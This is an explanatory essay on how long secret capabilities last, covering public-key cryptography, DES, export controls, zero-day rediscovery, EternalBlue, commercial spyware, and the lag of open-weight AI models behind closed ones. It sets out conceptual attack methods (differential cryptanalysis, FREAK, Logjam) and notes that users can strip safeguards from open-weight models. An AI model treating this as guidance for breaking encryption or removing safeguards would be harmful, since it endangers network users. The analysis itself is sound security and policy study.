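In the best-known version, RSA, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, to get N. The recipient also picks two numbers, e and d, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then publishes N and e. The sender turns a message M into C, and the recipient turns it back:

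C = M^e mod N

M = C^d mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, N is 33, the message 4 becomes 31, and 31 turns back into 4. An eavesdropper who could factor N into its two primes could work out d. Factoring 33 is easy, but a real N has hundreds of digits, and nobody has published a fast enough way to factor a number that large on an ordinary computer.

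James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the basic idea of public-key encryption in 1969. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone took it for granted that secure communication required a secret shared in advance. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company about a phone line on which the recipient added noise to mask the speaker's voice and then subtracted it. In January 1970 he proved that something similar was possible for encrypted text, but the proof used impossibly large tables of numbers. His colleagues looked for a practical version for more than three years. Clifford Cocks found one, essentially RSA, in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found two more in 1974.

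In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea of public-key encryption. Their November paper included a method, almost identical to Williamson's second, for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in April 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its discovery until 1997, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, so secrecy hid when the lag began, as it had with Colossus.

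| Access stage | Event | Years since first demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | Cocks's method at GCHQ, November 1973 | 0 |
| 2. Replication | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976; RSA, April 1977 | 3 |
| 3. Sale to outsiders | Commercial encryption devices, about 1985 | about 12 |
| 4. Ordinary use | PGP, free software, 1991 | 18 |
| 4. Ordinary use, without effort | Encryption built into Netscape's web browser, 1994 | 21 |

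GCHQ gained little from its lead, partly because the technology of the 1970s was inadequate (Cocks, 2008, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*). Commercial developers had the same problem, since the calculations were slow on the computers of the day. American developers also needed a licence to use RSA until its patent expired in September 2000 (Living Internet, *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*).

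The date when encryption came into ordinary use is debatable. Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991 so that anyone with a personal computer could encrypt email, but few people without technical training could use it properly. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with a later version, and most of them failed. Browsers could encrypt a credit card number without the customer doing anything, but most websites encrypted only sensitive pages, or none. Encrypted pages did not make up half of those loaded in Firefox until around January 2017, 43 years after Cocks's discovery.

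### An attack that stayed secret for sixteen years

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between its cash machines and its computers. The method IBM developed became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the full method but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, IBM kept its reasoning secret because publication would have revealed the attack to other countries. Coppersmith does not say when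 the NSA discovered the method, but the agency knew of it by the time of those discussions.

The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES repeatedly combines parts of the message, a, with parts of the key, k, through an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If b is the corresponding part of the second message, the key cancels out:

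(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the two messages without knowing the key. DES also passes the bits through substitution tables, which make the resulting difference uncertain, but some differences come out more often than others. In an example from Coppersmith, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, where an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs of messages, these biases reveal the key. IBM chose the tables to keep the biases small. An attack on the full cipher needs about 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker, more than a million gigabytes of text.

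Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and revealed it at a conference in August 1990. They reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break a version of DES with half the usual number of rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The method had stayed secret for 16 years, compared with three for public-key encryption.

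As far as anyone has shown, neither secret leaked. Each lasted until outsiders made the same discovery. Demand partly explains why outsiders took so much longer to make one discovery than the other. Computer networks were creating a need for secure communication between strangers, and Diffie and Hellman were looking for a way to meet it. Once someone had framed the problem, the solution needed only number theory that mathematicians already knew.

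Differential cryptanalysis was harder to discover. Few people outside government studied ciphers in 1974, and DES, the most prominent public target, had been designed to resist the attack. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. They say that FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, prompted their first version of the attack. Bert den Boer had already used some of the same ideas to break an early version of FEAL in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Several researchers came close to the discovery within about two years, once they had a weak cipher to practise on. This suggests that the state of public research mattered more than how well IBM and the NSA kept the secret.

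Two cases are too few to show how long such secrets typically last, and in both the secret came out. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that IBM had known about, he refused to answer.

### Export controls and the PGP investigation

After 1977 the US government could not keep public-key encryption secret, but it could still restrict the export of products that used it. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government readily approved mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, or 512 bits for RSA, which needs longer keys for the same security. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values as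 a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

PGP had no such limit, and copies reached other countries soon after its release. US customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry into Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the inquiry, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, since the rules did not restrict printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

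The distinction between paper and disk also led to lawsuits. The engineer Phil Karn was allowed to export a textbook that contained encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and a federal court dismissed his challenge in 1996. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that the controls violated the right to free speech, but later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the constitution protects source code as speech.

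By then the government had relaxed its export controls. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Developers could put their source code on the internet if they notified the government. The court cases and software companies both contributed to the pressure for change. The companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, as American satellite companies had.

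The controls hardly delayed foreigners who were determined to encrypt their messages, since PGP was free and the mathematics was in print. They mainly delayed strong encryption in ordinary American products sold abroad, by about six years counting from Netscape's first encrypted browser. Six years is an upper limit, because foreign programmers offered free tools that restored the browser's full strength. The intelligence agencies may still have benefited, since most people keep their software's default settings. Encryption became the norm on the web 17 years after the controls were relaxed, so the controls cannot explain most of that delay. Website owners also had to pay for certificates and set them up, until free automatic ones became available in late 2015.

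After the rules requiring weak export-grade encryption ended, many servers kept supporting it so that old foreign browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone who controls part of the network tricks a modern browser and a server into using a 512-bit RSA key. By then anyone could break such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted these keys.

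That May, another team announced Logjam, which did the same to Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. Most of the vulnerable servers shared one 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Many of them were American, so a policy aimed at foreigners was still making Americans less secure 15 years after it ended.

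### The weaknesses withheld in December 2026

Another discovery is now being kept secret, this time one made by private companies. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and its fellow AI developer OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

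The NSA (2026) had alluded to the discoveries three days earlier, when it urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could in theory break both RSA and Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. The British government learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but that there was no immediate threat.

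The companies have not disclosed the affected algorithms, the methods they used or the exact dates of discovery. Neither they nor the US government has said whether the weaknesses break an algorithm or only make it somewhat less secure than thought, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*. Anthropic was more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The work Anthropic published in late November on possible weaknesses in post-quantum methods is unrelated to the withheld findings.

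Anthropic and OpenAI say the government's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the withheld weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

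Switching encryption does not protect messages already intercepted, and the NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data to decrypt later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this problem with quantum computers in mind. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years and attackers will be able to break the old encryption z years from now, some data will be exposed whenever x + y is greater than z. A hospital that needs 4 years to switch and must keep its records private for 20 would need the old encryption to hold for 24 years. If the new weaknesses do allow decryption, z depends on how long someone else takes to find them.

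Two laboratories reached such findings separately, apparently within months of each other, which is a reason to expect others to follow soon. This resembles the cluster of work on differential cryptanalysis around 1990 more than the long silence before it. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A secret that must last until 2030 therefore looks less safe than one that must last until mid-2027.

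But the two discoveries do not prove that the secret will be short-lived. The companies did not say that they had found the same weaknesses. They also have some of the world's most capable models, so groups with weaker models may be much further behind them than one company was behind the other. Without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot calculate even the time between the two discoveries, and they don't know how many other groups have tried and failed. Rates of independent rediscovery are easier to estimate for software flaws because there are far more of them.

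The announcement may shorten the time the method stays secret, because other researchers then know that there is something to find. Diffie and Hellman's paper of November 1976 described public-key encryption but gave no complete method for it, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had one five months later.

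## Software vulnerabilities and hacking tools

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider misuse the computer running it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. People call a vulnerability with no public patch a zero-day, because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. Half of a secret stock of zero-days would still be secret after about 3 to 12 years, depending on whose data one uses. After a leak, an exploit can spread around the world within weeks.

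The owner of a secret exploit can lose exclusive use of it in three ways. Someone else may find the same flaw independently, a thief or insider may leak the exploit, or the software's maker may release a patch. A patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program, which puts people who haven't installed the patch at greater risk than before.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

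Groups rarely let outsiders study the exploits they make. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, uses data on 207 exploits from a private research group, called BUSBY in the report. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and about 40% of the flaws they used were public by March 2016.

Using the 127 exploits with suitable records, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found it. Half became public within 5.1 years and a quarter within 1.5, but another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software predicted how long a flaw stayed secret, although the sample was too small to rule out such differences. They also calculated that an owner who checked its stock once a year and discarded whatever had become public would lose about 5.7% in the median year because outsiders had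 found and disclosed the same flaws.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a much larger set of flaws and found a higher rate of rediscovery. Their first version, in July 2017, estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They then found that many apparent rediscoveries in Google's Chrome browser were automatic duplicates or repeat reports from the same person. The revised version, in October, put the rate at 12.7% for 2,679 flaws, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones.

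If outsiders find a constant share r of the remaining secrets each year, the share still secret after t years is:

S(t) = (1 − r)^t

Half of the secrets are gone after ln 2 / −ln(1 − r) years.

| Share found each year | Source of the rate | Time until half are found | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 11.8 years | 75% | 56% |
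| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 5.1 years | 51% | 26% |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, top of the first estimate | 3.1 years | 33% | 11% |

The 12-year figure conflicts with the other results from BUSBY's exploits. A constant loss of 5.7% a year implies an average life of 17 years, but the estimated average is 6.9. One reason is that 5.7% is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, so a few years of heavy losses hardly affect it. Another is that the yearly figures include exploits that stopped working when programmers happened to rewrite the code, while the estimate of average life leaves them out. Nobody is known to have found those flaws, so leaving them out probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they were. For exploits like BUSBY's, the time until half become public is therefore probably between 5 and 12 years.

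The rediscovery rates in *Taking Stock* are also hard to convert into how long a flaw stays secret. Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only until a patch became public, since few people report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so the rate was far from constant. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. A flaw that stays secret for its first few months may therefore remain secret for longer than the table suggests. But criminals don't report the flaws they find, so the measured rate is too low.

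Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the kinds of flaws they counted. BUSBY's specialists had built a working exploit for every flaw in their sample, and about 60% of the flaws were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues counted reports to the makers of open-source programs, where anyone can read the code and many people look for flaws, often with similar automated tools. The reported flaws were all serious, but nobody had to show that an attacker could use them. Ablon and Bogart's sample is closer to what an intelligence agency would keep, so their lower rediscovery rate is the better guide to flaws that governments keep secret. However, they could detect a rediscovery only if someone made it public, so they would still have counted a flaw as secret if a rival government had found it and kept quiet.

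A later RAND cost study used an average life of about 1,100 days, or three years, for vulnerabilities in IT infrastructure. It estimated that one American military programme would need to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working.

### EternalBlue

Rediscovery rates don't count thefts, and a theft exposed the best-known secret of this kind, an exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to a Washington Post report cited in Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. Some of the agency's staff had wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, according to SC Magazine. The agency told Microsoft only after learning that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool.

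| Date | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue | – |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries and demanded payment. NotPetya looked similar but mainly destroyed data, first in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The leak had therefore given other states a tool they did not have to develop, and criminals could download it too.

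EternalBlue went from the first access stage to free public release without any known sale. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. A former NSA analyst told CyberScoop that spies and criminals would probably keep using EternalBlue for years.

Most of WannaCry's victims were exposed because they had not installed the March patch for the flaw it used. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been free for almost two months, but Microsoft released a free patch for Windows XP and other old versions only after the attack began. Slow patching explains less of the damage from NotPetya, which could also spread with stolen passwords and so reached some patched computers.

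The NSA still bears some responsibility for the unpatched computers. If it had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months. According to an Ars Technica article reposted on malware.news, the officials who warned Microsoft did not tell the public how serious the flaw was.

The same leak allows a crude check on the rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues note that outsiders had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak (20%). They warn against relying on this figure because nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

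### Commercial spyware

In the third access stage, governments that can't develop exploits can buy them. Ablon and Bogart collected estimates that about two dozen companies sold exploits to the United States and its allies in 2017. Some had only three or four customers. Sellers could work quickly, since BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit. Buyers usually demanded exclusivity, and some sellers leased an exploit for about two years instead of selling it outright, but these terms were hard to enforce.

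Exploits that more people had held seem to have lasted for less time. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the seven whose flaws became public lasted 1.4 years on average. A seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* said the average was closer to one year.

A police force without hackers can do little with an exploit alone. Spyware companies such as Israel's NSO Group combine exploits with software that reads a phone's messages and tracks its location, and sell the package to governments. When a patch disables one exploit, the company supplies another, so the customer is buying a service, as with satellite pictures. The lag between intelligence agencies first hacking phones remotely and companies selling that ability is impossible to measure, because the agencies have not disclosed when they started.

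Spyware companies now account for a large share of known attacks on phones. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 zero-days that attackers used that year, compared with a record 106 in 2021. Google attributed more than half of the 2023 zero-days in browsers and mobile devices to companies that sell spyware to governments.

Spyware companies charge high prices and prefer government customers, which has mostly kept their products from ordinary criminals, but they are as vulnerable to theft as the NSA. In July 2015 an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and within days criminals were using one of the company's zero-days.

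### From publication to attack

Most attackers don't need a secret exploit, because so many computers have publicly known flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, calculates the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. The average then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, meaning that the first known attack came before the patch on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

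A negative average means attacks typically began before the patch, but few individual flaws are close to the average. If attackers used seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three 23 days after it, the average would be about −7. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days. Attackers were most likely to exploit the others within a month of the patch. The average can therefore fall because attackers use more zero-days, or because defenders detect more of them, even if attackers are no faster at exploiting published flaws.

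Figures from other security companies seem to contradict one another.

- *Within 48 hours:* CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public demonstration code this quickly, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports. In the fastest case they took 35 minutes.
- *Within a week:* Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began this soon after disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.
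- *A median of 80 days:* VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives this for the time from publication to known exploitation, down from 120 days.
- *A median of 272 days:* Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, calculated this from 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue. For 47% of them, the gap was more than a year.

The longest figure partly reflects when officials recorded an attack. The government catalogue began only in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers had used since 2015 could not be listed until at least six years later. The shortest figure covers only flaws with published demonstration code, which gives attackers a head start, but Mandiant found no consistent relationship in 2023 between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks.

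Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published. AI tools that find flaws had contributed little to such attacks by then, since attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 published flaws that these tools had found.

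The evidence for a steady acceleration is also mixed. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 2026* that attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2025 data on or before the day of publication, up from 24% in 2024. The share fell to 23% in the first half of 2026, even though the median delay became shorter. Attacks on published flaws are probably starting sooner, but how much sooner depends heavily on which flaws a company counts.

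Defenders are much slower than the fastest attackers. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. WannaCry struck 59 days after a patch was released for the flaw it used, and at the median pace more than half of such flaws would still be open by then. A US government directive now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier) quotes intelligence agencies in five English-speaking countries, which found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. The flaw then becomes less useful as more owners patch or replace their systems.

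## How far freely downloadable AI models trail the best closed ones

The developer of a closed AI model can refuse a request, block a customer or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Users can train away the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights (the trained parameters) once they are on the internet, just as the NSA could not recall EternalBlue. For misuse, the delay before a capability reaches an open-weight model therefore often matters more than the delay before it reaches paying customers. Estimates of the open-weight delay for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. They differ partly because models and tasks differ, but much of the variation comes from the choice of test and starting point.

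### Looking back and looking forward

Analysts usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on a test, or on an index that combines many tests, and counting the time between the two releases. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier.

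By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. The lag is lowest on the day such a model is released, so figures for release day tend to be lower than averages over a whole period.

Let C(s) be the best closed score on date s, and O(t) the best open-weight score on date t. There are then two ways to define the lag:

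looking back from t: lag = t − (first date s when C(s) ≥ O(t))

looking forward from s: lag = (first date t when O(t) ≥ C(s)) − s

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released R1, which passed several of the same marks, on 20 January 2025. Looking back, the 4.3-month gap is how far behind open-weight models were in January 2025, and looking forward, it is also how long o1-preview's lead from September 2024 lasted.

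Anyone preparing for the spread of today's best closed model needs to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open models will take to match it. Nobody can measure that yet. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used, still ahead of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337. Averaging only the leads that have already ended would leave out Fable 5.2 and make recent lags look too short, a problem that also affects the data on recent biology techniques. A backward-looking lag avoids this bias but describes only capabilities that have already spread.

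Models soon get nearly every question on a test right, so comparisons over several years must link old tests to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar method borrowed from educational testing:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

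Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fits θ and δ to all the results together, then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind Raschka's index, also uses this theory.

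### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any passage of text, in February 2019, but withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Two recent Brown University graduates trained a replica of the full model and released it in August, so the public had a model of that size after six months instead of nine.

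GPT-3 took much longer to spread. OpenAI described it in May 2020 but did not release the weights. According to Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within 7 months, but did not release its weights either. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for access. Cottier found that the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Google and DeepMind had enough of both, and seem to have been slow because they did not yet realise how useful such a model would be.

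Image generation spread faster. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a comparable model, that August.

The stages of access for GPT-3 and o1-preview show how differently paid access and downloadable weights can spread.

| Access stage | GPT-3 (May 2020) | o1-preview (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Replication | Gopher, 7 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months at most |
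| 3. Sale or service to outsiders | OpenAI's online service, 1 month by invitation, 18 months for everyone | Same day |
| 4. Ordinary use | ChatGPT, 30 months | Same day, for ChatGPT subscribers |
| Similar weights that anyone can download | BLOOM, 26 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months |

People can sometimes download a model before paid access to a closed one opens to everyone. Stable Diffusion's weights were public about five weeks before OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2. A company that intends to publish a model's weights may also sell access first. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers.

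Anyone can download the strongest open-weight models, but they are too large to run on a home computer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 below. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

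However, few people need their own hardware, because any company with enough computers can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. If one company refuses a customer, the customer can try another.

### Llama 3.1 405B, behind by two months or sixteen

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the best closed models, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, on 13 May. But according to TIME, Epoch found later in 2024 that Llama had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023.

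Raschka and Epoch measured the lag in opposite directions. Raschka started from Llama and looked back for the first closed model with the same score, whereas Epoch started from GPT-4 and looked ahead for an open-weight model that matched it. Scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025 help explain why the results are so far apart. GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 128.1 and GPT-4o 128.4. Because Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4, a search back from Llama passes over GPT-4 and stops at a later model. If Llama had scored just over two points less, the same search would have led back to GPT-4 and given a lag of 16 months.

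Such a small difference can matter so much because GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. The next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. When the top score hardly rises for a year, a small change in an open-weight model's score can lengthen or shorten its measured lag by most of that year. The scores are far too imprecise to measure such small differences reliably. In a later version of the index, GPT-4's score has an uncertainty range from 121.5 to 134.

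Epoch's October 2025 analysis counted two models as level unless their scores differed significantly. By that rule, Llama had no lag, because it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, had already matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of tests, on which R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. An updated R1 closed that gap only in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months.

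Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to pass an early leading closed model in each. They conclude that this time has halved with each era. In the latest, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen for each. An open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and six months is less than a third below the previous era's 8.5.

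*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that the trend in a single index can mislead. In mid-2026 the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index was shrinking so steadily that a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 measures and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. The lag in coding had shrunk greatly, but most of the others had grown. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag, from a different index, was 93 days.

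### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025, Epoch estimated that freely downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline gave the figure as three months. The average gap in score on Epoch's index was 7 points.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. Epoch resampled its test results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the closed model as significantly better only if the open-weight model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the samples.

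This rule favors open-weight models, because a model that wins one sample in twenty has probably not caught up. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag. Epoch reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress. Six months is therefore a better estimate than four, based on the May data, of how long ago closed models first performed as well.

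The increase in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the earlier confidence interval includes four months and Epoch changed its procedure between the two estimates.

According to Raschka's December 2026 figures, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed models, and the best Chinese one was about three months behind. The American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. It had reached the level of Claude Fable 5, whereas the Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached that of Fable 5.1. Americans can download the Chinese model too, so three months is the relevant figure for public access by this measure.

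In February, Lambert (2026) estimated in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the gap was steady at about six months, and expected it to be six to nine months in future. These figures are judgements rather than calculations, but Lambert builds and promotes open-weight models, so the pessimism is unlikely to be self-serving. Lambert's main objection to the usual indexes is that developers can train their models to do well on popular public tests.

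### Training towards the tests

A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on leaked questions or on tasks that closely resemble the test, without improving it as much at other work. Developers of both open and closed models can do this, so it distorts the measured lag only if one group does it more.

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 suggest that this effect can be large. DeepSeek reported results that matched those of closed models about two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks, some not public, and found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's main index, puts the same model only 2.2 months behind.

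On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results, which makes a faulty installation a less likely explanation. Part of the difference may still come from the subjects tested, since CAISI weighted five fields equally and DeepSeek chose its own mix.

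*How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It set a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed each score.

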